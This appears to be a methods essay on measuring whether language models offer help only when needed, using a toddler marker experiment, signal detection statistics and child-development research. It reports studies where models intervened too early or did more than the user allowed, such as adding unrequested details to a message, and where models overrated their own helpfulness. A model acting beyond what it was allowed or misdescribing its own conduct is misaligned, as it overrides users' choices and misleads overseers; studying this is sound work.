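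Twenty annotators judged 8,000 responses, 800 from each of ten models, with one annotator per response. They could accept a decision to do nothing if holding back was right. If they rejected an intervention, they recorded whether it came too early or too late and whether it did too little or too much. The table shows six of the models, with figures as shares of each model's 800 responses.

| Model | Took no action | Wrongly took no action | Intervened too early | Did too much | Accepted overall |
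|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30.1% | 7.4% | 10.5% | 7.0% | 72.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 31.8% | 6.8% | 10.9% | 8.4% | 69.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 3.6% | 0.9% | 21.4% | 14.6% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.9% | 0.1% | 27.6% | 19.3% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.4% | 0.0% | 25.4% | 19.8% | 55.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0% | 1.5% | 27.8% | 17.3% | 30.4% |

The annotators rejected 3,575 responses, and 61.2% of those had intervened too early or done too much. Qwen3.8-27B never wrongly held back, but only because it took action in all but three of its 800 responses.

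Pei and colleagues' figures imply that, across all ten models, the annotators accepted about 74% of the decisions to take no action and about 53% of the interventions. The models could evidently have held back more often, though not necessarily three times in four, since they may have held back mainly in the clearest cases. The most common intervention was also the mildest, a notification or flag to draw the user's attention to something. It made up 69% of all responses and is the closest thing in this test to an offer with almost no downside.

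Two comparisons show that intervening more often can be better or worse. At 623 points in the scenarios that both models faced, Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened 28.9 percentage points more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Its rate of accepted interventions was 5.9 percentage points higher, but its rate of accepted restraint was 20.7 percentage points lower. At 201 shared points, Qwen3.8-27B intervened 27.4 percentage points more often than the smaller and older Qwen3.5-9B, and the annotators accepted its responses 14.4 percentage points more often. The smaller model often missed people who needed something or did too little for them.

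In the marker scene, handing over the marker solves the whole problem, so the question of how much help to give hardly comes up. It mattered a good deal here. In one scenario, a stored note allowed the agent to send a message with only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen3.8-27B sent just those words, and the annotator accepted it. Claude Opus 5.5 added a name, a place and a request for Saturday morning, and the annotator judged that this went too far.

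The share of early interventions also depends on how the researchers built the scenarios. In each one, a need develops over time, and there is at least one point when it is too early to act and a later one when it is too late. Restraint in this test therefore mostly means waiting. The thrown marker requires a simpler kind of restraint, because Tom doesn't want help and waiting won't change that. A model that misjudges timing could do badly on this test and still leave the thrown marker alone.

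An agent version of the marker scene could borrow the design and add the control it lacks. One run would include the drop and the reach, the other would include the deliberate throw, and both would use the same sorting task and commands. If the researcher paused each run after every event, they could also see when the agent stepped in.

### When judgement and choice come apart

A model's self-reported helpfulness may not match its choices. Andric compared the two in his 24 models. On a 15-item questionnaire, they rated their own altruism at 5.65 out of 7 on average, which he converts to 77.5%. In the two-option scenarios, they chose the generous option 65.6% of the time. Eighteen rated themselves at least five percentage points above their choices, and he concludes that models overestimate their own altruism.

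The two percentages are hard to compare, though. A self-rating of 5.65 out of 7 doesn't imply that a model will choose the generous option in 77.5% of cases, and some of those options are drastic, such as donating all of a hundred dollars or swimming out to a drowning stranger. A model could rate itself as helpful and still sensibly advise waiting for the lifeguard. The correlation between self-rating and choice is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the two scales matching. It was 0.36 and not statistically significant, so a model's description of itself was at best a weak predictor of its choices. Andric calls these choices behaviour, but each was only a letter, "A" or "B", given as advice to a friend, which is no closer to fetching a marker than an open reply is.

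*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) found a larger difference. It tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, on stories in which two patients need the same scarce treatment. One patient has done something unhealthy, such as smoking or drinking heavily. The models rated how responsible that patient was for the behaviour at an average of 4.43 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.42 for people in an earlier study.

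In a related set of stories, the models had to decide who should get a kidney when one patient had a harmful habit and another did not. People gave it to the patient without the habit 67.6% of the time. Models with extended reasoning did so 9.4% of the time, and models without it did so 24.7% of the time. Most models chose to allocate the kidney at random instead.

Hosseini and colleagues argue that choosing at random was not a failure to act on a judgement, because the models rated it unfair to decide on the basis of the patient's behaviour (5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.9 for people). Some models rated the patient highly responsible but still chose at random. In most of their written reasoning, they acknowledged the responsibility and then set it aside in the name of fairness. The models chose at random just as readily when asked only the allocation question, so the other questions hadn't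 prompted the random choices.

These models were allocating a scarce resource, a single kidney. Offering to pick up a marker takes nothing from anyone else, so the result doesn't predict whether a model will offer Tom too much help or too little. But it does show that a model's correct judgement can be consistent with an unexpected choice when the model also holds another view, in this case about fairness.

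In the marker scene, a comprehension check can show that a model correctly answers that Tom doesn't want the marker, but not why it offers to return it anyway. A researcher could adapt Hosseini and colleagues' question about unfairness and ask, in a separate conversation, whether offering Tom the marker would be useful, unnecessary or annoying. If the model calls the offer unnecessary and still makes it, its choice departs from its judgement. If it calls the offer useful because courtesy is always welcome, its choice and judgement are consistent, and the model differs from the toddlers about when help is called for.

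## Measuring whether help depends on need

Whichever format a researcher chooses, the coded replies yield a hit rate, *H*, for the need trials and a false-offer rate, *F*, for the no-need trials. Here are two invented models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, *H* | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| False-offer rate, *F* | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| *H* − *F* | 0.08 | 0.70 |
| Pooled accuracy, equal numbers of both trials | 54% | 85% |
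| Sensitivity, *d*′ | 0.77 | 2.12 |
| Criterion, *c* | −1.67 | 0.22 |

Model A is more likely than Model B to return a marker that Tom dropped, but it also returns nine out of ten markers that he threw away. Model B fails to help a fifth of the people in need, but its help depends much more on whether somebody needs it. A model that always offers help scores 50%, because half of the trials call for help, and Model A's pooled accuracy is barely higher.

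The last two rows come from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study judgements such as whether a listener has heard a faint tone. The theory assumes that each scene gives the model evidence that Tom needs help, and that the model offers help whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity is the difference in the amount of evidence between the need scenes and the no-need scenes, and the criterion is the position of the threshold.

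Both formulas use a function called *z*, which converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. For a proportion *p*, *z*(*p*) is the point with that share of the curve below it, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So *z*(0.50) is 0, *z*(0.98) is about 2.05 and *z*(0.10) is about −1.28. Then:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

For Model A, *d*′ is 2.05 − 1.28, or about 0.77, and *c* is −(2.05 + 1.28)/2, or about −1.67. For Model B, *d*′ is 0.84 + 1.28, or 2.12, and *c* is −(0.84 − 1.28)/2, or 0.22. A negative criterion means the model tends to offer help, and a positive one means it tends not to.

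The simple difference *H* − *F* is easier to understand, but it counts a gap of a given size the same anywhere on the scale. A model with rates of 0.54 and 0.46 has the same difference as Model A, yet its *d*′ is only 0.20. A paper should therefore report both *H* and *F*, since readers can calculate the other measures from them but not from a pooled score like LaMDA's.

Real models differ in this way. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined a benchmark that tests whether models call a software tool when they should. Two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had almost the same accuracy (0.65 and 0.64, with equal weight given to cases that called for the tool and cases that didn't). But gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have.

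Dong and colleagues also wrote their own questions, which resemble the marker pairs. One asks whether using a humidifier is wise in a very dry room, and its partner asks the same about a dangerously wet room, so only the need changes. Of the 21 models whose criterion they could measure well with reasoning switched off, 18 answered "Yes" less often than the situations warranted. By contrast, the models watching computer users mostly stepped in too often. A model's criterion is specific to a particular test, and Dong and colleagues found that the criterion measured with their questions did not consistently predict the same model's criterion elsewhere.

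Some of that reluctance was only a bias toward answering "No". Reversing the question to "Is using the tool a mistake?" revealed this bias, because "No" then meant using the tool. In four of the 16 models tested this way, the bias accounted for most of the apparent reluctance. A yes-or-no marker test needs the same check, so half of the prompts could ask "Would you hand Tom the marker?" and half "Would you leave the marker where it is?"

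### When *d*′ misleads

The formula for *d*′ assumes that the evidence varies as much among need scenes as among no-need scenes. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested a similar assumption in three small models answering factual questions, using the probability of each answer as the evidence. The assumption failed in every condition. In the two models with assistant training, the evidence for wrong answers varied about 0.5 to 0.65 times as much as the evidence for right ones.

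Nobody knows whether this holds for helping scenes, but it could matter a good deal. Suppose the ratio were 0.6 for Model A, with the no-need scenes varying less. If Model A offered help less readily, in only 10% of no-need scenes, it would still offer help in about 70% of need scenes. Its *d*′ would then be about 1.80 instead of 0.77, although it would be no better at telling the scenes apart. Model B, which offers help in 80% of need scenes at the same false-offer rate, would still be ahead, but by much less than the original figures suggest.

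The remedy is to measure each model at several levels of readiness to offer help and compare models at the levels where their false-offer rates match. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes one way to do this, in a study of whether models can recognise AI-written text. The researchers told the models that 20, 50 or 80% of the texts came from an AI. A marker study could likewise state how often people in the scenes need help.

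Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are, is a poor substitute. Cacioli found that it changed both sensitivity and criterion. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, also advises against lowering it to reduce noise. At temperature zero, a model that would otherwise pick "hand over the marker" 55% of the time in a forced choice picks it every time, so a weak preference looks like a strong one.

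Rates of exactly 0 or 1 cause another problem, because *z* is infinite there. The usual fix, the log-linear correction, adds half an offer to the count and one trial to the total. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* gives it in this form, with *N* for the number of trials:

corrected rate = (offers + 0.5) / (*N* + 1)

A model that offers help in 20 of 20 trials has a corrected rate of 0.976 and a *z* of 1.98. If it offered help in 1,000 of 1,000 trials, its *z* would be 3.29. A near-perfect model's *d*′ therefore depends partly on how many trials the researcher ran. The safest approach is to apply the correction to every model in the comparison and report the raw counts.

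The correction doesn't measure uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that the standard formula for error bars gives a width of zero when a model gets everything right, even though 20 successes don't prove that it can never fail. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which runs from 84% to 100% for 20 offers in 20 independent scenes.

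### Coding an ambiguous reply

These formulas require classifying each reply as an offer or not, but free-form replies often fall in between. The following scheme is a proposal, and its examples are made up.

| Code | Example | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Act | "I pick up the marker and hand it to Tom." | Offer |
| Proposal | "I'll get that for you, Tom." | Offer |
| Question about the goal | "Would you like that back?" | Separate category |
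| Conditional | "If he wants it, I'll pass it to him." | Separate category |
| General courtesy | "Let me know if you need anything." | No offer |
| Remark | "Tom has lost his marker." | No offer |
| Carrying on | "I keep reading." | No offer |
| Outside the story | "I'm an AI and can't pick things up." | Excluded, with the number reported |

"Would you like that back?" is the hardest case. Most people would hear an offer, because handing over the marker is the obvious next step. But the question also leaves open whether Tom wants the marker, which is what the test is about. Suppose a model asks this in 60% of trials in both conditions, hands over the marker in 35% of need trials and 5% of no-need trials, and does nothing in the rest.

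| Treatment of the questions | *H* | *F* | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as no offer | 0.35 | 0.05 | 1.26 | 1.02 |
| Count them as offers | 0.95 | 0.65 | 1.26 | −1.02 |
| Leave them out | 0.875 | 0.125 | 2.30 | 0 |

Whether the model looks reluctant or eager to help depends on how its questions are coded. Leaving them out nearly doubles its measured sensitivity, because this discards the trials in which the model was unsure. The researcher should therefore calculate the rates twice, counting the questions first as help and then as no help. The figures here were chosen to be symmetrical, so the first two values of *d*′ agree. Values from real replies may differ, and a clear difference would suggest that the assumption of equal variation had failed.

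Coders don't need to know the condition if they judge only what a reply offers, not whether the offer was appropriate. They see "I pick up the marker and hand it to Tom" without the scene, and the researcher adds the condition afterwards. Some replies reveal the condition, as in "Since he threw it down, I'll leave it there." The researcher can blank out the clause about the throw, or ask coders to guess the condition and then report how often they were right. Two people should code every reply independently, and the paper should report their agreement on the separate category by itself, because high agreement on easy cases can hide disagreement on hard ones.

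### Why 1,000 replies can be worth 33

Models are cheap to run, so a researcher might write 20 scene pairs and collect 50 replies to each version. The resulting 1,000 replies per condition are not 1,000 independent observations. If a model nearly always offers help in the paper-ball scene, the fiftieth reply to that scene adds almost nothing to what the first few showed about helping in general.

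Statisticians measure the problem with the within-scene correlation, *ρ*. It is 0 when replies to the same scene are no more alike than replies to different scenes, and 1 when every reply to a scene is the same. With *m* replies per scene, the design effect is 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, and the effective sample size is the number of replies divided by the design effect. If *ρ* is 0.6 and each scene has 50 replies, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.6 = 30.4, so 1,000 replies have an effective sample size of about 33.

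| Scenes | Replies to each | Total replies | Effective sample size if *ρ* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 29 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 33 |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 33 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 294 |

After about five replies per scene, a researcher gains far more from writing new scenes than from rerunning the old ones, though extra replies still make the rate for each scene more precise.

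The 0.6 is invented. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.27 among answers to the same prompt about personal values. At that correlation, the 1,000 replies would provide about as much information as 70 independent ones. A marker study would have to estimate its own correlation from a pilot.

Reworded versions of one scene are not independent tests. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, gave a small model school mathematics problems generated from templates by changing details. Results on problems from the same template had a correlation of about 0.74. The model's score on 100 problems typically varied by 2.7 percentage points from one draw to the next when each problem came from a different template, and by 9.2 points when all 100 came from only ten templates. In the ten-template case, error bars that ignored the templates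 contained the true score about half the time instead of 95% of the time.

A study that rewrote each of Warneken and Tomasello's ten tasks ten times would have the same structure. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) sensibly treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all the replies to them as one unit. By that rule, the hundred rewritten texts would count as ten units, which is few for any claim about helping in general.

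### Analysing the scenes in pairs

The need and no-need versions of a scene share a plot, an object and a setting, so the pair is the natural unit of analysis. For each pair, the researcher finds the share of replies that offer help in each version and subtracts the no-need share from the need share. The researcher then averages these differences and bases the error bars on how much they vary between pairs. Miller recommends the same subtraction for comparing two models on one set of questions, because it cancels whatever makes a question easy or hard for both models.

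This changes the conclusion for Model A. If its 2,000 replies were independent, the 95% interval around the difference of 0.08 would run from 0.06 to 0.10, and Model A would clearly show differential helping. But if the differences for the 20 pairs have a standard deviation of 0.20, which is compatible with a within-scene correlation of 0.6, the interval runs from −0.01 to 0.17, and the model might not respond to need at all. The interval around Model B's difference of 0.70 would stay above zero even if the standard deviation across its pairs were twice as large.

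A mixed model, a regression that allows for differences between scenes, can do this in one step and give *d*′ as well. In this version, *P* is the probability that the model offers help in a given version of scene pair *j*:

*z*(*P*) = *a* + *b* × need + *u*ⱼ + *v*ⱼ × need

"Need" is coded as ½ in the need version and −½ in the other, so *b* is *d*′ for a typical scene and *a* is −*c*. The term *u*ⱼ allows some scenes to attract more offers than others in both versions, and *v*ⱼ allows need to matter more in some scenes than in others.

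Researchers sometimes omit the last term. For example, *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes 20 items in matched versions and a check that lets only the overall level vary between items. In a marker study, this check would assume that need makes the same difference for the cabinet as for the marker, which could make the error bars too narrow. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives a similar warning and uses its own first attempt at a mixed model as the example.

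Twenty pairs are still few for these methods. *GYROval* (2026) cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum for standard errors that allow for clustering. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, these standard errors were too small when data were scarce, and only a Bayesian model that included the grouping gave reliable intervals. Whatever the method, publishing the number of offers for each version of each scene lets others redo the analysis. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) notes that the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2 reports a harmful response to four of 328 prompts, but not how many of the five responses sampled for each prompt were harmful, so readers can't work out how often a single response was harmful.

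### Checking what the model and people understood

A comprehension check should cover both the events and the goal, because a model can correctly report that Tom threw the marker and still answer that he wants it back. In one test, *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* mixed questions about characters' intentions with factual questions about the same stories. In other tests, it followed the main question with "Why?", and two raters scored the explanations from 0 to 2. Similar questions about the marker could be "Where is the marker now?", "Does Tom want it back?" and "Why?"

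That study asked every question in a fresh conversation that repeated the story. For the "Why?" after a false-belief question, the conversation also included the model's answer to that question. A marker study should do the same.

Dropping the scenes that a model misread changes the question being answered. Model A might return nine out of ten thrown markers overall but have a false-offer rate of 0.50 among the scenes it understood. Both figures are worth reporting, because the first describes the model's behaviour and the second helps to explain it.

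Adults should read the same texts, because the researcher may be wrong about what the texts convey. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, describe a case where this mattered. In a well-known test, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and a model has to say what somebody who reads the label will believe is inside. Models that had passed this test failed when critics made the bag transparent. The critics assumed that people would find the change trivial. When other researchers tested people, the participants also did worse on the altered versions, though still better than the models.

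In a marker study, each adult could read ten scenes in the need version and the other ten in the no-need version, so that, as with the toddlers, nobody would see the marker both dropped and thrown. Forty adults would provide 20 replies to each text. They should get the same final question as the model, and blind coders should score their replies mixed in with the model's. If adults offer to return the thrown marker 30% of the time, a model that offers 35% of the time is hardly overeager. If adults offer equally often in both versions of a scene, the pair is badly written. Adults can be polite by typing "I'd hand it to him" without any effort, so this baseline describes how people answer such texts, not how often they would get up to help.

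### How the test can hide what a model can do

A low hit rate might mean that the model can't recognise need, or that something else about the test made it difficult. Developmental psychologists call such difficulties task demands. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) tested whether task demands also affect language models by measuring the same abilities in 13 models with a more demanding and a less demanding method. For number puzzles, the more demanding method had the models write the answer, and the less demanding one checked whether they gave it a higher probability than the alternatives. For grammar, the first method asked the models which of two sentences was more correct, and the second checked whether they gave the correct sentence a higher probability.

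The models generally did better with the less demanding method. The gap tended to be larger for smaller models, and this link with size was statistically significant in three of the four areas tested. All the models were base models with at most 70 billion parameters, so the size of the gap in a 2026 assistant is unknown. Even so, if a small model is less selective than a large one about offering help in open replies, the researcher should compare them again with a forced choice before concluding that the small one is worse at recognising need.

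A forced choice also includes the solution among its options, so it may raise both the hit rate and the false-offer rate. If *d*′ stays the same and only *c* falls, the options have made the model more likely to offer help, whether or not it is needed. If *d*′ rises, the open format probably understated the model's ability to tell the scenes apart.

When a prompt improves a model's performance, the improvement can be ambiguous too. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), models and people played a repeated game in which an employee chooses whether to work or shirk and tries to anticipate whether the boss will inspect. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4.1 earned an average of 18.5, significantly less than people. When the prompt made it predict the boss's move first, it earned 27.8, about as much as people, which suggests a hidden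 ability. Gemini 2.0 Flash also improved, from 14.2 to 22.4, but its predictions were right less often than chance, so its better score evidently didn't come from understanding the boss better.

Hu and colleagues recommend listing the demands of a test and adding control conditions that check whether a model can meet them. In the simplest control for the marker scene, Tom asks, "Could you pass me that marker?" The model has to accept its role in the story and describe the right act, but it doesn't have to work out what Tom wants. A model that fails here may have trouble with the fiction or the format, so its failure to help in the ordinary need scene is weak evidence about anything else. A second control could state that Tom wants the marker but not have him ask for it. If the model helps in that scene but not when Tom only reaches, it probably failed to infer his goal from the reach.

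Safeguards against shortcuts, such as extra objects in the room, unfamiliar names and accidents that leave nobody in need, make it harder for a model to succeed by matching words, but they also give it more to keep track of. Hu and colleagues make the same point about theory-of-mind tests, which measure theory of mind less purely as they become trickier. To identify the cause of any fall in *d*′, a researcher can run the plain pair first, then add one complication at a time and have adults read each new version.

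## What a difference in offers can and cannot show

Suppose that, after all these precautions, a model offers to return the marker Tom dropped but not the one he threw, and is just as selective in the other scenes. It may be responding to words such as "accidentally". It may recognise the experiment. It may have learned from stories in its training data what people do when somebody drops something. It may have inferred what Tom wants. Or it may have a general disposition to see people's goals met, which would show in many other situations too. All five explanations predict an offer for the dropped marker only, so choosing among them requires scenes in which their predictions differ.

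### Words, famous experiments and familiar routines

The four crossed texts already test for word association. If a model passes Tom a marker that he threw down and now can't reach, it isn't just responding to the word that describes how the marker fell.

Before testing a large model, researchers can also check how much the wording gives away the answer. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) compared 32 language models with human annotators on how responsible or blameworthy the characters in short stories were. They gave the same questions to simpler programs, including a keyword-scoring rule and mBERT, a much smaller language model they had trained on the task. On responsibility, mBERT agreed with the annotators 43.47% of the time and Google's Gemma 3 4B agreed 43.13%, while random guessing among the four possible answers would give 25%. Moderate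 agreement with people is therefore weak evidence of understanding, since a far simpler program can reach it.

For the marker study, a researcher could train a word-counting program on half the scene pairs and test it on the other half. If the program can identify which of the unseen scenes involve a need, the need versions share wording that sets them apart, and the writer should revise them.

No set of scenes can exclude every kind of association, though. The words "reaches", "marker" and "too far" also form a pattern. A system that had learned enough such patterns would offer help in the same scenes as one that worked out what Tom wanted, so we couldn't tell the two apart by collecting more replies.

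A model might reproduce the finding that toddlers returned the dropped marker but not the thrown one because it recognizes the experiment. This is a realistic worry because LaMDA sometimes cited published studies in its answers. If recognition explains the difference in offers, the difference should be smaller in unpublished scenes. The researcher can write new scenes and use adults' replies to match them in difficulty with the old ones. If the difference is just as large in the new scenes, that is evidence against recognition.

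The odd results from 2006 provide another check for memorisation. Toddlers tended to put the clips on the board whether or not the man wanted them there, and they seldom moved the bottle off the chair. A model that had memorised the results in detail might copy these oddities. A model that offers to move the bottle only when the man wants to sit down is not reproducing the published table, although it may still remember the general finding.

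Asking the model where a scene comes from helps less. If it names Warneken and Tomasello, its training data covered the study, but if it doesn't, the study may still have influenced its reply. Recognizing the study also doesn't rule out understanding the scene, since a psychologist who knows the experiment well could still pass Tom his marker because Tom wants it.

Kosoy's team changed names and wording but kept the published plots. Yu and colleagues reworded classic scenarios from research on blame and wrote a second set based on posts to a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their conduct. A marker study could also combine published plots with everyday incidents. The everyday incidents would have to be private or newly invented, because popular Reddit posts may be in the training data too.

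A model could also be selective because it knows a script, the psychologists' term for stored knowledge of how a familiar event usually goes. When somebody drops a pen, a person nearby picks it up and hands it back. When somebody throws something away, people leave it there. Unlike an association with one word, a script survives rewording and applies to objects and people the model has never met in a text. To test for it, the researcher needs a scene in which the usual routine doesn't fit what this person is trying to do. Here is a constructed pair:

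- Tom is laying markers in a line across the floor. He tosses one towards the end of the line, and it rolls to your feet.
- Tom is finding out how far markers roll across the floor. He tosses one towards the far wall, and it rolls to your feet.

Tom tosses a marker on purpose in both scenes. In the first, putting it in the line would help him, but in the second, touching it would spoil his measurement. A model that has only learned to leave thrown things alone should do nothing in either scene. If the model adds the marker to the line in the first scene and leaves it where it stopped in the second, a simple script like that can't explain the difference.

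The model's offers would still have some value if it relied on a script. Adults probably return dropped pens out of habit most of the time, and the habit works well unless the other person has an unusual purpose.

### From a known goal to an offer

The scenario with markers on the floor also tests goal inference. If a model makes the same offers when only Tom's purpose changes, it either hasn't inferred the purpose or isn't using it. But inferring a goal doesn't explain why anyone helps. A pickpocket may be very good at working out that a man is looking for his train ticket, yet have no wish to help him find it. Something else must lead a model from "Tom wants the marker" to an offer to pass it to him, and this could be assistant training, a script, or simply a prompt that ends with "What do you do?"

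A more general link would be a standing disposition to see the goal met, where "disposition" means a stable pattern of choices and implies nothing about feelings. A model with this disposition should change its method when the usual one fails, for example by sliding the marker across with a ruler if it can't carry it. It should make similar choices as a chat assistant and as an agent with other work to do, and it should stop once Tom has what he wants. If its selective offers disappear when the format changes, or continue after somebody else has returned the marker, it probably doesn't have this disposition.

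These explanations are mostly compatible. A model can recognise the experiment and also understand the scene. A script can supply a good first guess about what Tom wants, and careful inference can correct that guess when the scene is unusual. A disposition to see goals met requires some way of identifying them, either by inferring them or by reading them in the prompt. The explanations conflict only when one factor is claimed to explain all the offers. If a reach raised the offer rate by 55 percentage points and the word "slips" raised it by 25, both would contribute, and reporting the two effects would be more useful than choosing one explanation. The contribution of each factor could also vary between scenes, with a script being enough for the marker and inference being needed for the cabinet.

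### When the model offers every time

A model that offers to return both markers may have misread the scene with the thrown marker, or it may have recognised the throw and offered anyway, out of politeness or because its training rewarded offers. The table shows how a comprehension check would distinguish these two explanations.

| Answer to "Does Tom want the marker back?" | The model offers it | The model doesn't offer it |
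|---|---|---|
| Yes | It misread the throw and offered help | It misread the throw, but something else prevented an offer |
| No | It recognised that no help was needed and offered for another reason | It read the scene correctly and held back |

The question in this check prompts the model to consider something it may have ignored when it made the offer, so a correct "no" shows only that the model can work out what Tom wants when asked. The researcher can avoid this problem by giving the model a reason to help only when needed. Both versions might begin, "Tom has asked not to be disturbed unless he needs something." If the model then leaves the thrown marker but still returns the dropped one, it can use the difference when it replies, and its earlier offers probably came from politeness or habit. If it misreads the throw as an accident, the instruction gives it no reason to treat the two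 scenes differently.

Separating politeness from training is harder, because a model can learn politeness from ordinary text before assistant training. One could compare the base and trained versions of a model, as in the study with the cat and the cup, but have both continue the marker scene as a story. If characters fetch the thrown marker equally often in both versions' stories, the habit can be explained without assistant training.

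### The dispute about toddlers' motives

Psychologists have a similar argument about why toddlers also tell the two markers apart. Warneken, Tomasello and their colleague Robert Hepach believe that toddlers help out of concern for the person. Michael and Székely (2017), in *Goal Slippage*, call this psychological altruism, meaning that the helper aims to benefit the other person as an end in itself, not as a way of winning praise or company.

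The main evidence is that rewards don't increase helping and that toddlers will leave a toy to help, but critics have replies to both points. As Michael and Székely explain, the psychologist Audun Dahl found that families commonly encourage and praise children of 11 to 25 months for helping at home. An experimenter who offers no reward therefore can't undo earlier ones. Margarita Svetlova and her colleagues found that 18-month-olds rarely helped when it meant temporarily giving up a treasured object of their own. Children of 30 months did help, though less than when they didn't have to give anything up.

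An inner reward is harder to classify. Toddlers seem happier when they give treats away than when they receive them. If a child helps to get that warm feeling, she is not acting purely for the other person. But a defender of altruism could say that the feeling is how concern for others moves people to act. Until the theory specifies whether the feeling is the child's goal or part of how her concern moves her to act, the finding isn't clear evidence for or against it.

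Hepach, Haberl and colleagues (2016), in *Toddlers Help Anonymously*, tested whether toddlers help for recognition. In their second study, an adult arranged objects, such as toy animals in a fenced field, on a table in front of an 18-month-old. A colleague called the adult away, and the adult left the last object on the edge of the table. Somebody outside then pulled a hidden string to make the object fall.

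| Situation | Children who put the object back |
|---|---|
| Adult wanted the object on the table and had left the room | 12 of 16 |
| Adult wanted it there and was in the room, facing away | 10 of 16 |
| Adult did not want it there and had left the room | 4 of 16 |

The first and third groups differed significantly (*p* = 0.012), so the children were not just tidying up. They also helped when nobody could thank them immediately. The groups are too small to show that the adult's presence makes no difference, and the difference between the second and third groups was not quite significant (*p* = 0.073).

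The first study is weaker evidence. A ball fell into a box, and the child could return it to an adult by lifting a handle. When the adult was hidden behind a curtain, 9 of 24 children lifted the handle if she needed the ball, and 9 of 24 did so if she had thrown it in as part of a game. More children lifted the handle in the game when they could see the adult, but her visibility made almost no difference when she needed the ball. This suggests that children treated the two situations differently, but not that those who lifted the handle for the hidden adult did so because she needed the ball.

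### Helping without concern for the person

Michael and Székely propose that a toddler may take over somebody's goal without caring about them, which they call goal slippage. A toddler who watches a woman reach for a pencil identifies the outcome that the movements are aimed at, the pencil in the woman's hand. Representing that outcome then triggers the same impulse to act as one of the child's own goals would. In an older idea, goal contagion, the child instead catches the goal "get the pencil". That would lead the child to keep the pencil, which toddlers in these experiments generally don't do.

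Goal slippage explains anonymous helping well, because the outcome is the same whether or not anybody is watching. But the researchers who proposed the theory acknowledge a problem with it. People imagine all sorts of events without trying to bring them about, so something must suppress most of these impulses. The researchers suggest a test with adults. If suppression takes effort, people should help more when a second task occupies their attention.

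The two theories also make different predictions about what happens if the adult gives up. A child who has taken over the goal should carry on and may even protest, whereas one who cares about the adult should stop once the adult no longer wants help. Hepach and colleagues came close to testing this in the group where the adult didn't want the object on the table. The adult put the object in its place, and all the pieces stayed in position for five seconds. Then the adult picked it up again, said it wouldn't go there after all, and turned towards the basket. Only 4 of 16 children restored the original arrangement. This is some evidence against goal slippage, but a supporter could reply that the children had taken over the adult's newer goal of putting the object away.

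Jeremy Carpendale, Dahl and Markus Paulus put more weight on toddlers' interest in doing things with other people. Carpendale and two colleagues warn that calling an act "help" assumes too much about the motive. A toddler may put laundry into a box and soon take it out again, which looks more like joining in than helping. Dahl and Paulus argue that genuine concern for others appears towards the end of the second year, and that earlier acts come from an interest in company or in seeing actions completed.

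In an experiment that Michael and Székely discuss, infants helped an adult more after rolling a ball back and forth with her than after playing beside her with a separate toy. The 2019 experiment in which children met two adults at once also supports this view. Both adults showed interest in the object, but only one needed help. In the thrown-marker scene, the man neither needs the marker nor shows interest in it, so children might be responding only to whether he shows interest. The one-and-a-half-year-olds in the 2019 experiment looked at both adults in about 99% of trials but didn't favour the one in need. They may have noticed the difference without acting on it, and a model may do the same.

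A text version can separate need from interest in the same way, by having Tom reach for a marker on the floor while another of the same colour lies beside his hand. A model that responds to need would offer help less often than when he has no other marker, while one that responds to interest would offer just as often.

Defenders of the altruistic explanation can answer that toddlers help adults who have left the room, when there is nobody to join in with. Michael and Székely point out that a child might still think of the task as shared, especially after playing with the adult. They suggest testing whether infants would help someone reach a goal that is bad for her, since a child who only wants to take part should help anyway. They knew of no direct test in 2017, and the experiment in which children withheld chocolate from someone it would make sick involved five-year-olds.

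Pupil measurements can also help test whether toddlers want to do the helping themselves, because people's pupils widen when they are aroused. In a 2012 study by Hepach, Amrisha Vaish and Tomasello, two-year-olds' pupils widened when an adult dropped a crayon and couldn't reach it. The children's arousal afterwards was similar whether they or somebody else had helped, and in both cases it differed from their arousal when nobody helped. This makes it less likely that toddlers help only to earn credit or take part. It doesn't favour altruism over goal slippage, though, because a child who has taken over the adult's goal should also relax once anybody achieves it. Paulus and two colleagues argue that a wish to interact or to comply with a request could also explain the pupil findings.

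### What a prompt cannot reproduce

Placing Tom outside the room would show whether a model's offers depend on his presence, but no prompt can make the model's help anonymous. Somebody wrote the prompt and will probably read the reply, and telling the model that nobody will read it only adds a sentence to the scenario. The model may also have learned to produce replies that raters liked, which would still shape its replies when no rater is present.

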